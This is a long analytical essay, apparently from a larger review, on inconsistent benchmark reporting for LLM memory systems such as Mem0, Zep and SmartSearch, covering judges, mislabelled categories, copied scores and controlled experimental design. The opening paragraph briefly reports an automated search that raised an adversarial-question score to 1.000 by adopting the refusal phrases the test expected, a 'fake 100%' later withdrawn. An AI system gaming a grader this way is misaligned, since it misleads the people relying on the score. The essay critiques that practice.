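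The value of r depends heavily on the marking rule. In Tanguturi's analysis, 444 of the 446 questions have an empty reference answer, and a test program in Mem0's code marked every reply wrong when the reference was empty, so a system that correctly declined to answer got the same mark as one that invented something. A marking rule can also raise scores. *Omni-SimpleMem* (2026) describes an automated search for a better memory system, tested on one conversation with 199 questions, in which the score on adversarial questions rose from 0.447 to 1.000 after the system adopted the refusal phrases that the test expected. AutoMem, another memory project, withdrew what it calls a "fake 100%" on this category and now reports a score there only if a judge has marked the answers.

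Differences between systems are also large under a single strict rule. *MemForest* (2026) tested several systems on the adversarial questions, each with three answering models. A local version of Zep passed 6.7% to 11.4% of them, Mem0 13.9% to 22.4%, and MemoryOS 28.9% to 44.8%. According to *MemForest*, the current public test programs from Mem0 and EverMemOS skip these questions.

### Ten scores for one system

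Other groups have also measured Zep. In *MemStrata* (2026), a paper on a memory system that runs on local hardware, a Qwen model answered from passages Zep had retrieved earlier. Memori Labs, which develops a rival memory product, tested Zep with GPT-4.1-mini. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a much lower score with the same model in *Overall reasoning performance on LoCoMo (test)*. Derehag and colleagues reproduce a score from the EverMemOS paper, and Zep has published two newer scores of its own. A dash in the table marks a detail not given alongside the score.

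| Source of the score | Zep's accuracy | Answering model | Judge | Judge's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chhikara and colleagues, April 2025 | 65.99% | GPT-4o-mini | — | Generous LoCoMo prompt |
| Zep's first claim, as told by Winks | 84% | — | — | — |
| Mem0's recalculation, as told by Winks | 58.44% | — | — | — |
| Zep, corrected | 75.14% | — | — | — |
| Zep, December 2025 | 80.32% | — | — | — |
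| EverMemOS paper, 2026 | 85.2% | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | Seven-step rubric |
| Memori Labs | 79.09% | GPT-4.1-mini | — | — |
| Wizwand | 61.6% | GPT-4.1-mini | — | — |
| *MemStrata*, 2026 | 59.29% | Qwen | — | — |
| Zep's *Agent memory built for production* | 94.7% | — | — | — |

Three of the Zep scores were measured with the same answering model, GPT-4.1-mini, but the highest is 23.6 points above the lowest. The same three sources report full-context baselines of 80.6%, 87.52% and 91.2%. Since the baseline doesn't involve Zep, its 10.6-point range must come from differences in the prompts, the judges or the text of the conversations.

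Zep scores below the full-context baseline in all three of those sources, by 19.0, 8.4 and 6.0 points, and by 6.9 points in Chhikara and colleagues' test. Only Zep's corrected post puts Zep above the baseline, by 2.2 points, but Zep took that baseline from Mem0's paper and didn't measure it again.

Zep's score also depends on how much text it retrieves. Mem0 lists six scores Zep has published for different retrieval settings, from 62% with the smallest to 83% with the largest. The 80.32% score comes from a setting Zep chose for its speed, with an average search time of 189 milliseconds. So even if everyone used the same models and prompts, Zep's LoCoMo score could vary by 21 points.

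### Each company leads on its own page

Both companies now publish pages that compare the two products, and each page favours its publisher on LoCoMo:

| | Mem0's accuracy | Zep's accuracy | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zep's page | 91.6% | 94.7% | Zep by 3.1 points |
| Mem0's page | 92.5% | 80.32% | Mem0 by 12.2 points |

Mem0 compares its newest score with an old Zep score. Zep cites Mem0's April 2026 score, which is 0.9 points lower than the one Mem0 publishes now.

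Zep promises "Same reader prompts. Same judge." on its page and lists Mem0's accuracy as 91.6% with an average of 6,956 tokens of retrieved text. Mem0 had already published the same two numbers, so Zep probably copied them instead of running Mem0 again. The promise could still be true if Zep tested its own product with Mem0's published prompts and judge, but then Zep tested only one of the two systems.

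On its page, Mem0 compares its 94.4% on LongMemEval with 71.2% for Zep. Zep got that score with GPT-4o as the answering model, and now reports 90.2% on its own page. Winks reports that GPT-5.4 both wrote and judged the answers for the newer score. The 19-point increase therefore reflects a newer answering model and a different judge as well as any improvement in Zep's memory. Mem0 has not published the configuration behind its 94.4%, and the score comes from its paid platform, which has optimisations that the open-source version lacks. Tanguturi lists three complaints from users who ran Mem0's public test and could not reproduce the published LoCoMo scores.

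Copying scores can also introduce errors. Mem0's article comparing its product with Zep gives 63.8% as the full-context baseline for Zep's LongMemEval test. Zep reported a baseline of 60.2% with GPT-4o, and 63.8% was Zep's own score with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. This error shrinks Zep's gain over full context with GPT-4o from 11.0 points to 7.4.

A copied score can later be presented as independent evidence. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* lists Zep's 94.7% as a claim and adds that "third-party tests" by ByteRover, another memory company, put Zep at 75.1%. That is Zep's own corrected score of 75.14%, rounded, and ByteRover's 66.9% for Mem0 matches the 66.88% in Mem0's 2025 paper. ByteRover may have copied both numbers, which is a simpler explanation than Mem0's suggestion that ByteRover tested different models or settings.

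Mem0 warns readers that none of the systems on its leaderboard had the same models, judge or retrieval settings. It still lists their scores in one table and reports its own score of 92.5% in the opening lines. penfieldlabs criticizes the field in general for presenting mismatched scores together.

### SmartSearch and its two protocols

Derehag and colleagues handled the problem more carefully when they presented their system, SmartSearch, in March 2026. SmartSearch searches the raw conversation rather than building a memory. It looks for words from the question, ranks the passages with two small models, and gives the best ones to the answering model.

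They found that published LoCoMo scores fell into two incompatible groups. One follows the protocol of the memory system MemOS, with GPT-4o-mini as both answering model and judge and a simple correct-or-wrong verdict. The other follows EverMemOS, with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles and a seven-step reasoning rubric. They ran SmartSearch under both and split their table in two:

| Protocol | System | Accuracy | Who ran it |
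|---|---|---|---|
| EverMemOS | SmartSearch | 93.5% | Derehag and colleagues |
| | EverMemOS | 92.3% | Copied |
| | Full context | 91.2% | Copied |
| | Zep | 85.2% | Copied |
| | MemOS | 80.8% | Copied |
| MemOS | SmartSearch | 91.9% | Derehag and colleagues |
| | SmartSearch without an index | 91.0% | Derehag and colleagues |
| | Memora | 86.3% | Copied |
| | Full context | 77.1% | Derehag and colleagues |

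The table's scores for rival memory systems are all copied. Its notes give the source of each copied score and warn against comparing scores across the two groups.

The full-context baseline scores 14.1 points higher under one protocol than under the other. It has no memory layer, so a better memory layer can't explain the gap. The gap can't be attributed to any one cause because at least five things changed together: the answering model, the answering instructions, the judge, the judge's instructions and the text itself. The full conversations averaged 26,792 tokens in one test and 20,281 in the other. Different people also ran the two tests. Derehag and colleagues did not change one factor at a time, so there are no intermediate scores.

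A more lenient judge alone is unlikely to explain the gains of both the full-context baseline and SmartSearch, unless it treated their wrong answers differently. Under the MemOS protocol, 22.9% of the baseline's answers were rejected, so the new judge would have to accept 62% of those to raise the baseline's score by 14.1 points. SmartSearch had 8.1% of its answers rejected. If the new judge accepted the same share of those, SmartSearch would have gained 5.0 points, but it gained only 1.6.

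SmartSearch's measured lead over full context also depends on the protocol. It is 14.8 points under the MemOS protocol and 2.3 points under the EverMemOS one. Derehag and colleagues report both figures, but their introduction gives only the larger.

On LongMemEval-S, the SmartSearch paper again copies its rivals' scores from the EverMemOS and Memora papers. It calls the conditions identical because the answering model, the judge and the answering prompt were the same. SmartSearch scored 88.4% and Memora 87.4%, a difference of five questions out of 500. A small difference between the teams' programs could produce a gap of that size, even with matching models.

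### The same category name for different questions

Tables that combine scores from several papers can also mix up the question categories. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) points out that LoCoMo's paper describes the categories in one order and its released data numbers them in another:

| Number in the data | Questions | Type in the released code | Type by the paper's order |
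|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | Multi-hop | Single-hop |
| 2 | 321 | Temporal | Multi-hop |
| 3 | 96 | Open-domain | Temporal |
| 4 | 841 | Single-hop | Open-domain |

Readers can tell which labels a paper used by checking which ones make the average of the category scores, weighted by the number of questions, equal the overall score. SmartSearch's scores under the EverMemOS protocol were 91.1% for single-hop, 91.3% for multi-hop, 80.2% for temporal and 96.7% for open-domain questions. These average 89.2% with the code's labels and 93.5% with the paper's order, and Derehag and colleagues report an overall score of 93.5%. The copied EverMemOS scores average 92.3%, their overall score, only with the code's labels.

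The two rows of the table therefore use the same names for different questions. Matching them by question changes the picture:

| Questions | SmartSearch | EverMemOS |
|---|---|---|
| 841 single-hop | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| 282 multi-hop | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 321 temporal | 91.3% | 89.7% |
| 96 open-domain | 80.2% | 70.8% |

Derehag and colleagues compare scores on different sets of questions when they report that SmartSearch leads every rival by more than 20 points on open-domain questions and trails EverMemOS by about 10 on temporal ones. They attribute the lead to keeping the original wording of the conversations, which structured memories lose. But the lead comes from comparing SmartSearch's score on 841 easy questions with EverMemOS's score on 96 hard ones, and the temporal gap comes from the reverse mistake. On matched questions, SmartSearch is level or ahead in every category. The mismatch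 doesn't affect its overall score.

Mem0's paper uses a third set of labels. Its category scores reproduce the overall scores of all six memory systems only if "open-domain" means the 841 single-hop questions, "single-hop" the 282 multi-hop questions and "multi-hop" the 96 open-domain questions. *Scalaris* mixes different sets of labels in one table. Its scores for Mem0 and Hindsight follow the labels in Mem0's paper, and its own scores follow the order in LoCoMo's paper. Zep's category scores reproduce its overall 75.14% only under yet another set, in which "temporal" means the 841 single-hop questions. *Scalaris* claims a dominant result in the table's multi-hop column, but its own 90.34% there is for the 321 temporal questions, while the scores of 51.15% for Mem0 and 70.83% for Hindsight are for the 96 open-domain questions. On the 841 single-hop questions, which make up more than half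 of the test, Hindsight leads Scalaris by 95.12% to 93.10%.

Matching the labels also sheds light on the dispute between Mem0 and Zep. *Scalaris* prints the category scores behind Zep's corrected 75.14%, and they can be set beside the scores from Mem0's test of Zep:

| Questions | Zep as run by Mem0 | Zep as run by Zep | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 841 single-hop | 76.60% | 79.79% | +3.2 |
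| 282 multi-hop | 61.70% | 74.11% | +12.4 |
| 321 temporal | 49.31% | 66.04% | +16.7 |
| 96 open-domain | 41.35% | 67.71% | +26.4 |

The temporal questions account for 3.5 of the 9.1 points between the two overall scores, more than any other category. That fits Zep's complaint about the timestamps. But the scores rose in every category, so the timestamps can't explain the whole gap, and the two runs may also have used different judges or prompts.

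### Retrieval recall beside answer accuracy

Some published LoCoMo percentages measure retrieval recall rather than answer accuracy. Recall is the share of the needed evidence that a system finds, or the share of questions for which it finds that evidence. Computing it doesn't require generating or grading answers. Recall is usually much higher than accuracy, so a reader who mistakes recall for accuracy will overrate the system.

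Hebb Mind lists both in a comparison with Zep:

| System | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Hebb Mind | Recall among ten retrieved sessions | 95.75% |
| Hebb Mind | Answer accuracy, lenient judge | 77.9% |
| Hebb Mind | Answer accuracy, strict judge | 73.8% |
| Zep | Answer accuracy | 75.14% |

The page labels the measures and states that only the accuracy rows are comparable with Zep's score. Someone who read only the first and last rows would conclude that Hebb Mind is 20 points better. It is 2.8 points ahead with its lenient judge and 1.3 points behind with its strict one. Hebb Mind used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, so even the accuracy rows may not be comparable with Zep's score.

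Recall among ten sessions is also easy to score well on in LoCoMo. A conversation has about 27 sessions on average, so ten chosen at random would include a particular session about 37% of the time. Ten whole sessions also contain far more text than most memory systems give to the answering model.

High recall doesn't guarantee accurate answers. SmartSearch's search step finds 98.6% of the evidence, but without ranking, only 22.5% of it fits within the limit on text passed to the answering model. Accuracy was 76.8% without ranking and 91.9% in the final system. Part of that gain came from other changes, including a better answering prompt, which added 1.7 points, and passing the model about twice as much text.

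Vendors don't always explain the difference between recall and answer accuracy. Supermemory compared its LoCoMo recall of 83.5% with 69.3% for unnamed "major providers". On a later page, Supermemory warns that recall is "not interchangeable with answer accuracy" and advises readers to check the answering model, the judge and how scores were averaged.

Other measures cause similar confusion. *MemStrata*'s full title gives 90.91% "source-aware accuracy" on LoCoMo, but its score for correct answers on the usual 1,540 questions is 78.25%. Tanguturi's own system scored 8.8% on three LoCoMo conversations when graded by a program that looked for the exact wording of the reference answer. None of these figures can be compared with a judge's score, although all are percentages on the same benchmark.

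### How authors present a rival's score

Authors who compare their system with others can copy the rivals' scores or run the rivals themselves. Published comparisons fall into four groups:

| Practice | Example | What the reader can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Copied scores that the table doesn't mark | *Scalaris* | That the scores come from other tests |
| Copied scores with a note | Zep's chart | Whether the test conditions match |
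| Rivals rerun by the author | Chhikara and colleagues | Whether the rival was set up well |
| The author's system tested under two protocols | Derehag and colleagues | How the rivals would do in the author's hands |

*Scalaris* reports 90.77% for its own system, with Qwen3-32B as the answering model, alongside 75.14% for Zep and 66.88% for Mem0. The Zep and Mem0 scores are identical to those the two companies published in 2025. The table lists answering models only for Scalaris and for Hindsight, which used Gemini 3. Scalaris's 1.2-point lead over Hindsight therefore comes from comparing systems with different answering models, and its 24-point lead over Mem0 comes from comparing a system from late 2026 with a version that Mem0 has since replaced.

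A short note takes little effort and prevents the worst misreadings. In an earlier post, Zep put a dagger next to the scores it took from the paper on MemGPT, another memory system. But a note shows only where a score came from. Zep's chart of corrected scores also has a note, but the reader still can't tell whether Zep's judge graded as leniently as Mem0's.

Rerunning rival systems lets researchers use the same models, judge and prompts for each one, but it also lets a competitor choose the rival's settings, which Zep complained about. *MemStrata* describes its 59.29% score for Zep as a replay of stored passages, not a new test of Zep's current service. *MemStrata*'s main score also came from prompts averaging about 20,900 tokens, against 5,500 for its earlier version, which scored 72.86%. Part of the 5.4-point gain over that version may come from giving the model more text.

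A published lead can disappear when systems are rerun. *SwiftMem* (2026) compares several memory systems on LoCoMo Refined, a cleaned version of the benchmark with a stricter judge. EverMemOS had a large lead on the original benchmark but lost it on the refined one, where SwiftMem scored 61.5 and another system, Nemori, scored 62.9. Reports that copy EverMemOS's original score therefore repeat a lead that depends on the original questions and judge.

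Some authors publish details that make their scores safer to copy. CortexDB, a company that makes its own memory system, reports 86.9% on LoCoMo as 1,339 correct answers out of 1,540, with a count for each category. Anyone copying the category scores can use the counts to tell the 841 single-hop questions from the 96 open-domain ones. *CoMem* gives the date on which GPT-4o judged its answers, 22 July 2026, and says that the service didn't reveal which dated version of the model it was running. It also states that an answer counted as wrong if the program couldn't read the judge's reply. AutoMem warns that its scores may shift when OpenAI updates the model behind the name "gpt-4o", and tells users how to keep the version fixed.

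## What a controlled comparison requires

Better notes on copied scores would prevent some misreadings, but showing whether A's memory layer is better than B's requires running both systems under matched conditions. What has to match depends on the claim. A comparison of language models or of memory layers must keep everything else the same, while a comparison of finished products needs only the same questions, judge and scoring rule.

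The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, makes a similar distinction in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to use the same graders, rubrics and scoring criteria in every comparison, but how strictly they should standardise prompts and model settings depends on what they want to learn.

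An evaluator comparing memory layers also has to decide which models count as part of the layer. In *MemoryLake on MemoryArena* (2026), the memory system MemoryLake and the plain retrieval baseline used different embedding models for search, which may account for part of any gap between them. *User as Code* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash to write and judge every system's answers, but two of the rivals, Mem0 and A-MEM, built their memories with GPT-4o-mini. Such differences are acceptable if the claim is about each layer as its makers supply it, but to support a claim about how a layer organises memories, the evaluator has to match the embedding and memory-building models too.

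### Six steps from answers to results

1. Store every answer.
2. Mark all the answers with one judge and one prompt.
3. Check the judge against human labels for each system.
4. Mark everything again with a judge from another model family.
5. Run the whole test again.
6. Compare the systems question by question.

The stored file should hold more than the reply. For every LoCoMo question, *Eywa* (2026), a paper on another memory system, keeps the question, the reference answer, the reply, the retrieved text and the verdict. The file should also record failures. In the MemoryLake study, 90 of 386 final queries (23%) produced no answer. With one of the benchmark's agents, the code then sent the entire run record, about 9 megabytes, to the judge. The judge rejected it as too long, and the query disappeared from the results instead of scoring zero. When the judge itself fails, Fu and colleagues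 count the case as unresolved rather than wrong.

Answers graded with different judge prompts need to be regraded with the same prompt before their scores are compared. *Uni-Mem* (2026) tested two released versions of the memory system Memory-R2 with a judge prompt modelled on Mem0's. The overall scores were 9.73 and 9.23 points lower than the published ones. The paper attributes the drop to the judge prompt, but rerunning the models also produced new answers, which may have affected the scores.

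People have to label answers from each system separately, because a judge may be more lenient with one system's mistakes than with another's. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how little a high agreement rate guarantees. If a judge agrees with people on a share r of a system's answers, its score for that system can be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction. Two systems could have opposite errors, so the order is certain only if their true scores differ by more than

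2(1 − r)

Wu and colleagues measured 97% agreement between the judge and people on LongMemEval. If that rate held for each system, the judge would be certain to rank two systems correctly when their accuracy differs by more than 6 points. A and B are 4 points apart, so the judge would need to agree with people on more than 98% of each system's answers. These thresholds assume the worst case, since real judges err in both directions and some of the errors cancel out.

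A modest number of human labels can reveal only large differences in how accurately a judge grades each system. In a random sample of 200 answers from a system that is 82% correct, about 36 are wrong. If the judge rejects 30 of those, its specificity is 0.83, with a 95% interval from about 0.68 to 0.92. That uncertainty could move the system's score by about 2 points either way. Samples of this size from two systems would probably show that a judge rejects 95% of one system's errors and 60% of the other's, but they would miss a difference of a few points.

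A second judge helps find errors that the first one makes consistently. *EnSIMem* (2026) marked its answers with GPT-4o-mini and with Qwen3-32B and reported the scores separately, so readers can see whether the systems' ranking depends on the judge. On MT-Bench, Anand found that two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77. Judges from different families also disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so a second judge from the same family would reveal fewer of the first one's errors. People should label the answers on which the two judges disagree, plus a random sample of the rest, because both judges can make the same mistake.

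Reruns show how much the scores vary by chance, but only if each run is new. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges had stored their earlier replies, and at first it returned exact copies for 99.8% of the repeat requests. The judges would have seemed perfectly consistent if the identification numbers on the replies had not revealed the copies. Reruns also repeat any error that comes from the prompt or the model. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' answers, explains that agreement between runs only shows how the scores would generalise to further runs of the same prompt and model.

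### Comparing the same questions in pairs

As with the agent harnesses, only the questions on which A and B disagree help show which is better. Suppose A answers 410 of 500 questions correctly and B answers 430:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 385 | 25 |
| A wrong | 45 | 45 |

B wins 45 of the 70 questions on which they differ. McNemar's test asks how often chance would produce a split at least that uneven, and here the answer is about 2% of the time. With b questions that only B got right, a questions that only A got right and n questions in total, the standard error of the gap is

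√(a + b − (b − a)² / n) / n

This gives a standard error of 1.7 points for B's lead and a 95% interval from 0.7 to 7.3 points. The rough calculation, which treated the two scores as independent, gave an interval from −0.5 to 8.5 points.

With three runs, the evaluator should average each question's three marks before comparing the systems. Treating the 1,500 answers as 1,500 independent questions would make the result look more certain than it is. On LoCoMo, the ten conversations are the independent units. A more elaborate option is a mixed model, a regression that estimates each question's difficulty along with each system's accuracy. In AI 800-3, a report on statistical methods, NIST applied mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that this approach measured uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods without regression.

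### Fixed protocols and crossed designs

Under a fixed protocol, every system runs with the same answering model, judge, prompts and settings. *MemDelta* (2026), for example, started each question with an empty memory, used one prompt template, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers. Its controls included no memory (2.2% correct), randomly chosen passages, and the full history (49.8%, 2.6 points above plain retrieval). The random passages show how much of a memory system's score comes simply from giving the model more text.

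A fixed protocol shows which system is better under that protocol. In a crossed design, the evaluator runs every system under every combination of two or more choices, such as the answering model and the judge, which also shows whether the systems' ranking changes. For agents, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in at least two harnesses, with the same tasks, test programs, model settings and stopping rules. The harnesses should differ in something likely to matter, such as how they shorten the agent's history.

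Adding more questions doesn't remove a judge's error, and it doesn't replace crossing systems with answering models and judges. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the effects of the model, its temperature setting and the scoring method shrink only if the evaluator runs several alternatives for each.

Testing every combination soon takes many runs, because two options for each of five choices make 32 combinations. Evaluators can test all combinations of the choices that users will vary or that are likely to change the ranking, and fix the others. For memory layers, the answering model and the judge are the obvious candidates. Rerunning only one system takes fewer runs but shows less. *User as Code* compared its system with five rivals under a fixed protocol, then reran only its own system with GPT-5.4 on 120 questions.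 That rerun can show whether the system's score holds up with another model, but not whether it still leads, because the rivals were not rerun with that model.

### Tuning each system under an equal budget

A common objection to fixed protocols is that they favour the systems that suit them. Zhang and colleagues accept this, though they endorse fixed protocols as one valid design. In an extreme case from the MemoryLake study, the benchmark stored the agent's full record of work as one memory after each step of a task, with up to 216,751 tokens. Mem0's online service rejects anything above 100,000 tokens, so the queries failed and the test didn't measure Mem0's memory. The study then shortened each stored record for Mem0, the only change it made to the code for a particular system.

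Evaluators can answer the objection by letting each system use its own configuration, with the same tuning budget for all. The budget could be a number of trial configurations, a number of tuning questions or a sum of money. Each choice favours some systems, since an equal number of trials helps those with few settings and an equal sum of money helps cheap ones. The evaluator should therefore choose the budget before tuning starts and report it with the results. Tuning can cover prompts, the amount of retrieved text and the model's settings, but never the judge or the scoring rule.

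Tuning must use different questions from the final test. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good configurations on the 500 test questions, and any two of them get different results on a random 14% of the questions. The best of the 20 would score about 2.2 points above its true level by luck, which is most of the lead that many memory papers report.

As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests tuning on 70 to 80% of the questions and testing on the rest. On LongMemEval, that would leave only 100 to 150 of the 500 questions for the final test. With 125 questions and 14% disagreement, the approximation used for coding agents gives a smallest reliably detectable gap of about 9 points. Evaluators who want to detect a 4-point gap would do better to tune on other data and test on all 500 questions. On LoCoMo, they should split the questions by conversation.

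It is better still to compare the systems both under the fixed protocol and with each system's best settings. If A leads in both comparisons, the protocol doesn't explain its lead. If the order changes, the fixed protocol probably suited one system better, and the tuned result is more useful to someone who can adjust the settings.

### A plan for A and B

To find out whether A's or B's memory layer is better, an evaluator could run both, plus a full-context baseline, on the 500 LongMemEval-S questions. X is the answering model that A's developers used, and Y is the one that B's developers used. With three runs, that makes

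3 systems × 2 answering models × 500 questions × 3 runs = 9,000 answers

The two teams' judges then each mark every answer, which gives 18,000 verdicts. The results might look like this:

| | Model X, A's judge | Model Y, A's judge | Model X, B's judge | Model Y, B's judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory layer A | 82 | 87 | 84 | 89 |
| Memory layer B | 74 | 83 | 78 | 86 |
| Full context | 66 | 79 | 70 | 82 |

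The table includes both published figures. A scored 82% with model X and A's judge, and B scored 86% with model Y and B's judge. B's published score is 4 points higher, but A leads in every column of the table.

A main effect is the difference that one choice makes, averaged over the other choices. A's memory layer averages 85.5 and B's averages 80.25, so the main effect of the memory layer is 5.25 points in A's favour. Averaged over the two memory layers, model Y scores 6.75 points higher than model X. Averaged over all three systems, B's judge gives scores 3 points higher than A's.

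Averaged over the judges, A leads B by 7 points with model X and by 3.5 with model Y, so the interaction between memory layer and model is 3.5 points. The choice of judge changes A's lead less, from 6 points under its own judge to 4.5 under B's, an interaction of 1.5 points. The 3-point difference in the judges' strictness would not by itself affect the ranking.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), which tests models in several agent harnesses on medical tasks, uses a formula that separates these effects. With memory layers c in place of harnesses, it reads

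y<sub>cmr</sub> = μ + α<sub>c</sub> + β<sub>m</sub> + γ<sub>cm</sub> + ε<sub>cmr</sub>

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for memory layer A with model Y |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Average over both layers and both models | 82.875 |
| α<sub>c</sub> | Effect of the memory layer | +2.625 |
| β<sub>m</sub> | Effect of the answering model | +3.375 |
| γ<sub>cm</sub> | Interaction | −0.875 |
| ε<sub>cmr</sub> | Variation in run r | Averaged out here |

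The first three values add up to 88.875. System A's actual score with model Y, averaged over the judges, was 88, so the interaction is −0.875. The effects separate this cleanly only if every combination has the same number of runs, which is one reason to rerun all of them.

The evaluator can be much surer of the main effect than of the interaction. Suppose A and B give different results on 14% of the questions in a single run, half of the variance in the difference between them comes from reruns, and the results with the two models are unrelated. With three runs, A's lead with one model has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Averaged over both models, the lead is 5.25 ± 1.9 points, which is clearly above zero. The interaction is 3.5 ± 3.8 points, which could be zero. The evaluator could report that A's memory layer is better with these two models, but not that its advantage depends on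 the model.

If changing the judge had reversed A's lead, the evaluator would have to turn to the human labels. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) shows that such interactions can be large. Across several tasks and languages, the interaction between judge and prompting strategy explained 5.6% of the variance in scores, compared with only 1.2% for strategy alone.

### What re-grading would cost

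Providers charge by the token, so the cost of re-grading depends mainly on the length of the prompts and verdicts. Assume that each verdict needs 500 tokens of input (the instructions, question, reference answer and reply) and up to 300 tokens of output, the limit that Fu and colleagues set for their judge. With p<sub>in</sub> and p<sub>out</sub> as the prices in dollars per million tokens, marking N stored answers once costs at most

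N × (500 × p<sub>in</sub> + 300 × p<sub>out</sub>) / 1,000,000

Prices change often and differ widely between models, so the table uses three round price levels, from a small judge to a very capable one.

| Price per million tokens, input and output | A's and B's 1,000 published answers | All 9,000 answers in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 and $0.80 | $0.34 | $3.06 |
| $1 and $4 | $1.70 | $15.30 |
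| $5 and $25 | $10.00 | $90.00 |

If both teams had kept their answers, re-grading all 1,000 with one judge would cost at most $10. A judge that reasons at length costs more. At 2,000 output tokens per verdict and the highest price, grading the 9,000 answers would cost about $470. Setting the output token limit too low is worse, because Anand found that some reasoning judges returned empty replies when the limit allowed only for a score.

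Generating the answers costs far more than marking them. The 3,000 full-context answers need about 345 million input tokens. If the memory layers pass on 30,000 tokens per question, as Observational Memory does, their 6,000 answers need another 180 million. Building two memories for each of 500 histories in three runs takes at least another 345 million. At $1 per million tokens, the input alone costs about $870, before any discount for repeated text.

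Judging can take more model calls than answering and still cost less, because a judging call is usually short. *Ground Truth First* (2026), another comparison of memory systems, used about 15,000 of its 34,076 model calls for judging, more than for answering. Human labels may be the largest expense after the answers. If people label 200 answers from each of four combinations of memory layer and model and spend a minute on each answer, the 800 labels take about 13 hours.

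### When a full rerun is impossible

Often nobody can repeat both tests, because a provider has withdrawn a model or a company won't give access to its system. Three partial fixes are still possible.

If both teams tested the same reference system R, each team's score can be compared with R's score in the same test. Suppose R, a plain retrieval system, scored 70% in A's test and 76% in B's. A is then 12 points above R and B is 10 points above it, which puts A ahead by 2 points. This assumes that switching protocols would change the scores of A, B and R by the same number of points.

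The assumption held fairly well for the two Memory-R2 versions in *Uni-Mem*, whose scores shifted by 9.73 and 9.23 points, but two versions of one system probably make similar mistakes. The assumption failed badly in the SmartSearch tests, where full context gained 14.1 points under the second protocol. The same gain would have raised SmartSearch from 91.9% to an impossible 106%, but it actually scored 93.5%.

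Two reference systems allow a better correction if only the judges differ. When each judge makes errors at the same rates on every system, the scores from one judge are a straight-line function of the scores from the other. The strict and lenient judges from the earlier example would give two reference systems, with true accuracies of 60% and 80%, these scores:

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
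|---|---|---|
| Reference system 1 | 59.0% | 74.8% |
| Reference system 2 | 77.0% | 86.4% |

Each point from the strict judge corresponds to 11.6 / 18 = 0.64 points from the lenient one. A's 81.5% from the strict judge converts to 89.3%, which is exactly what the lenient judge would have given it. The conversion fails if A's mistakes are vaguer or more specific than those of the reference systems. A third reference system would help test this, because its scores should fall on the same line if the conversion holds.

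If a team has released its answer files, anyone can re-grade them. Re-grading removes differences between judges, extraction rules and denominators, but not between answering models.

The files also need checking before use. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared format for evaluation results, with an optional file for individual answers. The researchers used it to compare published HELM results with their own reruns of three models on fourteen benchmarks. On one benchmark, the published and new results came from the same recipe but covered different questions, because a data-processing step had changed the order of the rows. On another, one model family's published replies were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced text, so re-grading the published replies would only have repeated the zeros.

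Even without a correction, the agreement rate between two judges limits how far a score could move from one to the other. If A's and B's judges gave the same verdict on 97% of a sample of A's answers, A's 82% would fall between 79% and 85% under B's judge, still below B's 86%. At 95% agreement, the range would be 77% to 87%, and the order would be uncertain. These ranges ignore sampling error. The agreement rate must also be measured on A's own answers, because the rate for another system may be too high or too low for A.

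Missing replies can be bounded in the same way. In the earlier example, where B's harness dropped 24 of 500 replies and reported 86%, B's accuracy on all 500 questions is between 82.0%, if all the missing replies were wrong, and 86.8%, if they were all right. Bounds are reliable when their inputs are, but they are often too wide to show which system is more accurate when their scores differ by only a few points.

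### What to disclose

A short list of details would let readers judge most comparisons of memory systems. The table shows how the International Network's guidance and the Every Eval Ever format cover each item.

| Detail | International Network | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Questions used, exclusions, treatment of failures, averaging | Record the benchmark version and averaging method | Data source, metric and number of samples |
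| Answering model with date, provider and settings | Record all of these | Separate fields for each |
| Memory layer, the models inside it, and amount of retrieved text | Outside the scope, which is tests of models | Room for additional details |
| Judge, judge prompt and agreement with people for each system | Check a representative sample and keep the judge's logs | Fields for judge model and prompt |
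| Number of runs and uncertainty | Run several trials and report intervals | Fields for uncertainty |
| Configurations tried during tuning | Document each change and its effect | One record for each run |
| Who ran each test, and which scores are copied | Not a main concern | Fields for the source and its relation to the developer |
| Answers and verdicts | Keep full logs | Optional file of individual answers |

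The guidance has two gaps for this kind of comparison. It recommends checking the judge on a representative sample, but doesn't recommend a separate check for each system. It also covers only tests of models, so it leaves out a memory layer's internal models. For agents, Zhang and colleagues propose a Harness Card with seven headings, including tools, context management, and rules for retries and stopping.

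The US guidance is at an earlier stage. NIST published a draft of its own voluntary practices, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and reporting the results, and the International Network built on it. A newer NIST draft, AI 200-2, helps organisations design tests for their own needs instead of relying on standard ones, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Two organisations that follow AI 200-2 may therefore produce scores that can't be compared.

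A format helps only if people fill it in. *Evaluation Cards* checked for the few settings an outsider would need to rerun a test, such as the temperature and the limit on reply length. At least one was missing for 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where developers and outsiders both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers gave none. The judge isn't among these settings, so a result can pass this check without naming the model that marked the answers. Anand audited 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the authors had run their evaluation more than once.
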